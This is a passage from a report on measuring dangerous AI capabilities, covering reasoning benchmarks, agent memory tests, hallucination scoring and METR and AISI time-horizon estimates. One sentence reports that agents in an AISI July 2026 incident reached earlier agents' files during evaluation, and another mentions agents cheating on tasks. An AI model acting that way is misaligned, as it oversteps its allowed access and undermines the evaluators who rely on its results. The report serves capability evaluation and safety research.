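- **Impossible puzzles:** In another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, it has no solution, yet Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve it.
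- **The form of the answer:** When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for firm statistics.

The objection that some puzzles were impossible was correct, and Apple restricted that analysis to fewer than six pairs. The change made little difference to the finding, because most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

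Output limits explain less than they first seem to. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, well short of the token limit. In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues added that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, too early for the model to have run out of space. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided the problem of output limits by testing no more than eight disks.

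Lawsen's program test shows that the models could produce the general method, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the solution is probably in their training data.

In the most telling experiment, Apple's team put the solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Since having the method didn't help, their main difficulty must have been carrying it out rather than finding it. That is a real weakness, but a narrower one than the paper's title suggests. Evaluators can test for this directly. In *LEAD* (2026), the prompt supplies the strategy and the model writes down each move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a failure to keep track of the disks.

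Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offered an explanation that needs no collapse of reasoning. They proposed that a model makes small errors in deciding which earlier tokens to attend to, and that these build up until they push it to a wrong answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate, r, and the number of different directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two such directions, the formula reduces to:

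accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. If r is 0.00001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 100, about 67% at length 300 and about 10% at length 1,000. Accuracy appears to collapse suddenly even though the noise rate never changes. The formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts across eight kinds of task, but failed completely in one case.

If errors accumulate over many steps, checking each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used a separate model call for each move, gave it only the information that move required, and repeated the call until one answer had come up sufficiently more often than any other. Small models without special reasoning training were good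 enough. However, the researchers had divided up the task in advance, so the result demonstrates execution rather than planning.

Later models still have trouble with long calculations when they can't use tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 part of a logical formula and asked for the next term. To find that term, the models had to work out the effect of all the earlier terms and remove that effect.

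| Earlier terms | Sol without tools | Opus without tools | Sol running code | Opus running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the bottom row were server errors. In another test, two smaller models could keep a program that had just worked but could not run it on the next problem. Their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, so the benefit came from running the code, not just from having written it.

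Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to study the model's own reasoning. That was reasonable for their question, but it makes their results a poor guide to what a hacker's agent could do.

### From these scores to danger

These tests measure general abilities, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model knows how to exploit software or handle a pathogen. The games also follow fixed rules and have definite goals, whereas a real defender can change passwords, set traps or disconnect the network. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, but only the ExploitBench score is direct evidence of a dangerous capability.

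TasteVal comes closer, because developing AI is on Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities. The worry is that AI systems could speed up their own improvement faster than people can manage. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability that better research judgement alone would set off a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that progress on small, easily checked tasks using one chip carries over to research at the leading companies, which uses far more computing power and often lacks a clear measure of success.

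A sharp rise in these general scores is a good reason to repeat the direct tests of hacking or weapons work, even if the previous model did poorly on them. That model may have had most of the necessary knowledge and failed only because it couldn't organise a long attack.

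## Measuring memory and factual accuracy

An attack on a company's network can take hundreds of steps. An agent that finds a password early has to remember it until reaching a server that accepts it, and has to notice if an administrator changes it. The agent also needs correct facts about the software it is attacking, because a wrong command can fail or alert the defenders. Evaluators test memory and accuracy separately, although the two affect each other once an agent starts keeping notes.

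### Where a model keeps information

Apart from what it learned in training, a model can draw on information in three places. The most direct is its context window, the text it can take in at once, which holds the instructions, the conversation and any tool output. The second is a searchable store, where the scaffold can keep history that outgrows the window and copy passages back in when they seem relevant. The third is a file where an agent can write notes to reread in a later session.

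| Where the information is | What can go wrong | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's input | The model overlooks it among everything else | RULER, NoLiMa, GraphWalks |
| In a searchable store | The search returns the wrong passage or an outdated one | LongMemEval, MemoryAgentBench |
| In the agent's own notes | The agent never wrote it down, wrote it down wrongly or doesn't reread it | MemoryArena, Vending-Bench |

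Some tests fit more than one row. An evaluator can paste a year of conversations into the input, or leave them in a store for the agent to search. If the agent does much worse with the store, the search is probably at fault. The survey *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) instead sorts memory by whether it lasts within one exchange, through a conversation, or from one conversation to the next. That is a natural way to describe memory, but an evaluator can't use it to identify which component failed.

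### Facts hidden in long text

The oldest test of long inputs hides one odd sentence in a long document and asks about it. A model can pass by finding the sentence that shares words with the question, so later tests are harder. RULER, from 2024, has the model collect several facts, follow a chain of references, or find the most common words in the text. NoLiMa, from 2025, removes the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. For example, the document might mention that Maria's office overlooks the Colosseum, and the question would ask who works in Rome.

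The GraphWalks test fills the input with a list of connections between points and asks which points lie a given number of steps from a starting point, so the answer depends on entries scattered through the whole text. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 80.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's own test results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 21.4%. Developers have released several stronger models since.

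A good score on this kind of test helps an agent only if its scaffold keeps the original text in context. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold replaced earlier steps with a summary. If such a summary leaves out a password, the agent no longer has it, even if the model can search a million tokens well.

### Questions about the past

LongMemEval asks questions about a user's earlier conversations. The survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) lists the five skills it tests:

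- finding a detail in the history
- combining details from several conversations
- reasoning about when things happened
- using the latest version of a fact that has changed
- declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds an agent information in instalments. It tests whether the agent can retrieve facts accurately, learn a new task from examples, understand a long text as a whole and forget selectively. In the forgetting tests, a later statement contradicts an earlier one, and the agent has to answer from the later one. An agent used for hacking needs the same skill when an administrator changes a password. Agents from mid-2025 still had substantial trouble updating their memory and staying consistent over long stretches, but they are now too old for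 the result to be a good guide to current agents.

A question about the past also gives the agent a hint, because it points to the information that matters. *MemoryArena* (2026) notes that most memory tests use such questions about a fixed history. Its own tasks span several sessions, and the agent needs information from earlier sessions to complete later ones. The agent therefore has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need, as an attacker's agent would.

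Some benchmarks that simulate long projects don't test long-term memory. AA-Briefcase, for example, simulates business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models currently do each task in a separate run, without their own earlier submissions, and later tasks may come with standard reference files. This arrangement prevents one early mistake from lowering every later score, but it also means the benchmark can't show whether an agent would remember in week three what it did in week one.

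### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests memory and planning together by having an agent run a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock, is very simple, so the main difficulty is to keep doing such tasks sensibly for a long time. The agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. The paper also notes that the skills of raising capital and managing resources have dangerous uses. Earning money is one step in the self-proliferation threat that Shevlane and colleagues described.

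Vending-Bench 2 lengthened the task to a simulated year, and in a related version several agents compete, each running its own machine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not at the maximum setting. Testing only at the maximum would have understated what the model could do.

The final bank balance is easy to score, but it shows little about why an agent did well or badly. An agent might lose money because it forgot that it had already ordered stock, or because it remembered everything but misjudged demand. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, describes how other business simulations have tried to fix this, such as by tracing gains and losses to particular actions. *AutoVend* also measures how an agent's performance changes over time and with the size of the business.

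### Testing the same agent with and without memory

The most direct way to find out how much memory contributes is an ablation, in which the evaluator removes one component and leaves everything else alone. The same model attempts the same tasks with the same tools, once with its notes or store and once without. The gain from memory is then:

gain = score with memory − score without memory

Anthropic measured the effect of memory in June 2026 with Slay the Spire, a deck-building game. Access to files that persisted between sessions improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. The first ratio compares the models' gains. For example, Opus 4.8 might have risen from 20 points to 26 and Fable 5 from 30 to 48. The announcement gives only the ratio, so either gain could have been small.

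Both models had access to files, so the difference probably came from what they wrote there and how they used it. One game is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, a test without persistent memory will understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones and make progress look slower than it is.

In a memory ablation, the versions with and without memory should get the same total token budget. An agent that rereads its notes uses more tokens, so the test would otherwise partly measure the effect of using more tokens. The notes must also be empty at the start of each independent run, and the agent must have no other way to reach earlier agents' files, which some agents did in AISI's July 2026 incident. Evaluators who want to compare memory systems with each other should change only the memory system. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs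 Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) does this by keeping the agent framework fixed and swapping the memory behind it.

Removing the agent's notes shows how much they helped, but if they didn't help, it doesn't show why. A third run, in which the evaluator supplies good notes, can narrow down the cause. If the agent now succeeds, its own notes were poor. If it still fails, it either can't use notes well or lacks another ability the task needs.

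### Counting wrong answers and declined ones

A hallucination is a confident false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Hallucinations can also contradict the prompt. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

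The percentage of correct answers hides this behaviour, because it treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" as the same thing. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Declined | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers it gave | 47% | 17% |

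The two models scored the same for knowledge on this test. But Model A makes up answers to nine in ten of the questions it can't answer correctly, compared with one in five for Model B. Nearly half of the answers Model A gives the user are false.

In benchmarks, "hallucination rate" usually means the fifth row, but the last row is closer to what a user experiences. As a model learns more, it has fewer questions left to get wrong, so its hallucination rate can rise even as its users see fewer errors.

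In tests of dangerous knowledge, evaluators also need to count refusals that come from safety training separately. Otherwise, a knowledgeable model with strong refusal training will appear both ignorant and appropriately cautious.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace some hallucinations to the early stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Strangers' birthdays are hard to learn this way because, unlike spelling, they don't follow patterns. The researchers argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Some details of weapons work may be similarly rare in public text. A model's accuracy on well-known facts is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on obscure ones, so evaluators need to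 test the field they are worried about.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this training because of how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A developer who tunes a model to do well on these benchmarks will teach it to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked, nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, "I don't know" could score lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination.

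Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, state it in the question, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Declining still scores zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should expect to lose one point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). Applied to the two models above, the rule gives:

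| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −85 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −355 | −40 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At the highest threshold, both models score worse than a model that declines every question. The table holds their answers fixed across thresholds, but a model that could judge well what it knows would decline more often as the penalty rose. Evaluators can test whether a model does this by asking it the same questions at several thresholds.

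The argument about incentives is convincing because guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading. In late 2025, the hallucination rate on one benchmark was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, although their developers competed on many of the same leaderboards. Something else about how the companies trained these models must have mattered too.

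Even if the model can search the web, ordinary grading rewards it for guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

### From SimpleQA to AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a test of short factual questions, with each answer graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It is now mainly of historical interest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, another summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% right on a later version, SimpleQA Verified. It also covers a harder multilingual test, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. On that test the model answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and 55.2% with "unsure", so it usually declined to answer when it couldn't answer correctly.

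Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, went further by combining correct and wrong answers in one score. The benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if they were confident. A second model then marked the answers. One question asked for the heat content of a type of coke to one decimal place: "24.8" was correct, "25" was partly correct and "28.0" was wrong. The score is:

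net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5, although the instructions didn't tell the models the exact penalty. At launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, but every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

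In October 2026 the benchmark's makers replaced it with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly. The change of questions lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the improvement. Scores on the public and private questions are almost identical on average, which suggests that models haven't gained much by memorising the public ones.

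Subtracting Fable 5.2's net score from its accuracy shows that it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because those wrong answers are 57% of the questions it doesn't get right (21% of the total). However, if partly correct answers are rare, only about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

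Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5, had a similar profile. In June 2026 it ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but only 15th for avoiding hallucinations, the newsletter *Behold Mythos!* reported. If an evaluation counts only correct answers, a change in willingness to answer can also look like a change in knowledge. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers, but it also gave more wrong ones and had a slightly lower net score.

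These public scores are only a rough guide to dangerous capabilities, because none of the benchmark's six fields concerns weapons and the scores may not reflect the underlying model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 as a safeguard. Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.2 results "Default Fallback", which suggests that a similar arrangement was in place during testing.

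### Why fewer errors can mean more danger

Improved accuracy may help novices more than specialists, although only trials with people can measure by how much. A specialist will often notice and correct a wrong instruction, but a novice can't tell it from a right one and may spend weeks on a procedure that can't work. An answer of "I don't know" in place of a wrong instruction also helps the novice, because it shows what to look up elsewhere.

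An agent has a similar problem with its own mistakes. Suppose it guesses which version of a program a server is running and records the guess in its notes as a fact. In the next session it reads the note, plans an attack on that version and fails. If it blames the attack method instead of the note, it may waste the rest of its budget on variations. A better memory makes this worse because the false entry lasts longer, and such errors multiply over a long task. An agent that writes "unconfirmed" beside its guess, or checks the version before relying on it, can use the same notes much more effectively. Separate scores for recall and accuracy would not show this, but evaluators can test for it directly by planting a false note and seeing whether the agent checks it.

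Greater factual accuracy helps attackers, but it also makes ordinary use safer. A nurse asking about a drug dose and an engineer asking about a load limit both benefit from a model that is right more often and admits when it doesn't know. Developers therefore have good reasons to reduce hallucinations regardless of the effect on misuse. Errors would also be an unreliable safeguard, because a skilled attacker can filter them out and the next model may not make them. They could also cause harm themselves. For example, a wrong instruction for handling a toxic chemical could injure the person following it and others nearby.

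## Measuring how long a model can work without help

An agent that keeps good notes and checks its own guesses needs less supervision. In semi-autonomous operation, a person sets the goal and steps in only occasionally. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a current example, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

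The amount of supervision an agent needs limits how many agents one attacker can run. If each agent needs five minutes of attention every hour, one person can run at most 12. If each needs five minutes a day, the same person could run up to 96 in an eight-hour shift. OpenAI's researchers often run several coding agents at once.

Evaluators can measure a model's independence by counting how often people step in, checking how much of its finished work people accept, or finding how long a task it can complete alone.

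### Interventions and accepted work

An evaluator counts interventions by recording each time a person corrects the agent, answers its question or takes over. Developers can also collect data from their own staff. OpenAI published a follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, in November 2026, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported some of its results. Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running a trained model).

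The 46% figure doesn't measure how much help the model needed on the other tasks. A task where the model needed one short correction counts the same as one where someone had to get it unstuck twenty times, although a single short correction would hardly slow an attacker down.

Interruptions in everyday use are also hard to interpret. Users may stop an agent because it made a mistake or because they changed their minds, and users who aren't watching won't stop it at all. As people come to trust agents, they may hand over harder work, so the rate of interruptions could stay flat while the agents improve. To compare models, evaluators should therefore give each one the same tasks and record the reason for every intervention.

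Measuring how much of a model's work people would accept reveals problems that automatic tests miss. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The projects' maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

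Whether code is accepted depends on who judges it. A maintainer may reject working code because it is untidy or hard to maintain, but an attacker has little reason to care about that if the code breaks into the target. Low acceptance rates in ordinary software work are therefore weak evidence that a model poses little hacking risk. They are more informative about work in which mistakes can stay hidden for weeks, such as a laboratory procedure.

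### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check whether each attempt succeeded.
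2. It pays experts to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three experts take one, two and four hours, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For some tasks it has to use estimates.
3. It chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Reviewers check runs that may have involved cheating.
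4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from one hour to two.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

One way to write the curve is:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. To reach 80%, (t/h)^k has to equal one quarter, which gives:

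80% horizon = h / 4^(1/k)

If h is 4 hours and k is 0.6, then 4^(1/0.6) is about 10, and the 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes. The same curve gives these chances for other lengths:

| Time the task takes an expert | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

This model would fail 30% of one-hour tasks, which is poor for an assistant, but it would complete 20% of tasks that take an expert a working week. An attacker who gets one chance against an alert defender needs the reliability at the top of the table, while one with many possible targets may accept the reliability in the bottom row.

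In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. These values give a k of about 0.8 in the formula.

At very high reliability, the horizon is very short. With h at 4 hours and k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

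### What the number means

A four-hour horizon in METR's measurements refers to tasks that take human experts about four hours, though people often take it to mean that the model can run for four hours. Agents are typically several times faster than experts on the tasks they complete, so one might finish a four-hour task in less than an hour.

An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is one whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as repairing a complicated system where each fix exposes a new fault.

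On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task, and retrying helps mainly on tasks with mixed results.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work, so one measured on software can't be applied to laboratory biology. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

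### Time Horizon 1.1 and the November 2026 update

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised its estimates in January 2026 using a new task suite. The suite, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14.

The first five rows below come from that release. The last comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

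| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

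The estimates depend noticeably on which tasks are in the suite. Between the suite's two versions, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. It had also changed its testing software, but that had little effect on most results.

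In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide confidence interval, so she didn't take it literally, but the model had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

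Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. They added tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that were more open-ended. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

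The models did worse on work that needs judgement. In one task they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another they scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reported that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These two statements are hard to fully reconcile, but on either one the best models are still not comfortably good enough at the task.

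Part of the explanation may be how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, works best when a program can check the answer quickly, as with code and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. Much of hacking can be checked quickly, by testing whether an attack gained access. The fast trend is therefore probably a better guide to hacking than to running a weapons programme, where many decisions have no quick test.

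### AISI's cyber horizons

AISI applies a similar method to hacking, but usually reports the 80% horizon. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's short suite and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the leading models' cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. That figure is based on few models, so AISI recalculated it leaving out each one in turn, and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

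Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also couldn't tell how large the jump was, because both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which take an expert at most 12 hours. Under the token cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

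AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software results, using the 80% horizon and only models since late 2024, and got 4.2 months. This is close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months, which is reassuring because the two organisations wrote different tasks and timed different experts. The agreement is weaker evidence against errors from methods they share, such as using programs to mark the results.

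| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50%, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, 50%, since 2023 (Time Horizon 1.1) | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, 50%, since 2024 (Time Horizon 1.1) | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| AISI, cyber, 80%, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, 80%, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

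Small differences in doubling time greatly change a forecast. Over two years, the fastest rate in the table would multiply a horizon by about 300, and the slowest by 8. A trend's starting date affects the estimated rate about as much as the field does. METR's November figure falls between its two earlier estimates for recent years, so it confirms fast growth but doesn't show that growth has sped up again.

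### Uncertain human times

Only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human completion times. The other 26 rely on estimates, and they are the tasks that matter most for measuring the newest models.

The effect of errors in the human times depends on whether they are proportionally the same for short and long tasks. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would not change. If only the long tasks were wrong, the newest models' horizons would shift more than the older ones', which would change the shape of the trend.

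ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, accounting for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger experts, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

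METR thinks its task completion times are probably too long, because its experts start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so the model's time horizon would be shorter if measured against that person. For hacking, an outsider is often the right comparison, since most attackers also start out knowing little about the target's systems.

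Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

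This weakens comparisons between the early and later parts of METR's trend, because models could cross the flat stretch quickly without improving much. It matters less for today's leading models, because their horizons are well beyond 30 minutes, and Fithian found the relationship close to linear in that range. However, there were few tasks at the longest lengths to test this on.

### Clean tasks and messy work

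METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Most jobs involve other people, unstated expectations and results that a program can't score. In METR's own studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to argue that the gap between horizons on benchmarks and on real work is enormous. Naam compared horizons that other analysts had derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, for the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading models on 1 September 2026, the benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times the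 central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data.

OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones, so only the size of the gap is in dispute. The benchmark-based figures were converted from another index rather than measured directly by METR, and the 80% horizon is unusually sensitive to faulty tasks.

Suppose one workplace task in ten is impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. An agent must then succeed at 89% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. With the earlier curve (h of 4 hours, k of 0.6), the measured 80% horizon drops from 24 minutes to 7.5, although the agent is no less able. The 50% horizon drops only from 4 hours to about 2 hours 45 minutes. If one task in five were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon above zero. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of several objections.

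A comparison at 50% avoids most of this problem. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help, so their 50% horizon on that work is probably a little over two hours. If the horizon of a working week in METR's November update is also a 50% figure, it is nearly twenty times as long. The comparison is rough because the models and the definitions of success may differ, but the gap is too large to ignore when using a horizon to predict what agents will do in a workplace.

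The gap between the horizons on clean and messier tasks is more reassuring about some kinds of misuse than others. A company has to deal with whatever work comes in, but a criminal can choose only targets that suit the agent, so the horizon on clean tasks may be more realistic for that criminal. For an attack on a particular well-defended organisation, the horizon on messier tasks is probably more realistic, and testers learn more from a cyber range.

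### When models pass nearly everything

Evaluators can estimate a time horizon well only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. If it solves almost everything, they have to extend the curve beyond the longest task, and where it crosses 50% depends on a few lucky or unlucky runs.

If k is again 0.6 and the longest tasks would each take an expert ten hours, a model that solves 90% of them has a 50% horizon of about 390 hours. A model that solves 95% has a horizon of about 1,350 hours. With 31 long tasks, that is the difference between failing three and failing one or two. The evaluator would also have to estimate k from the same few failures, which adds to the uncertainty.

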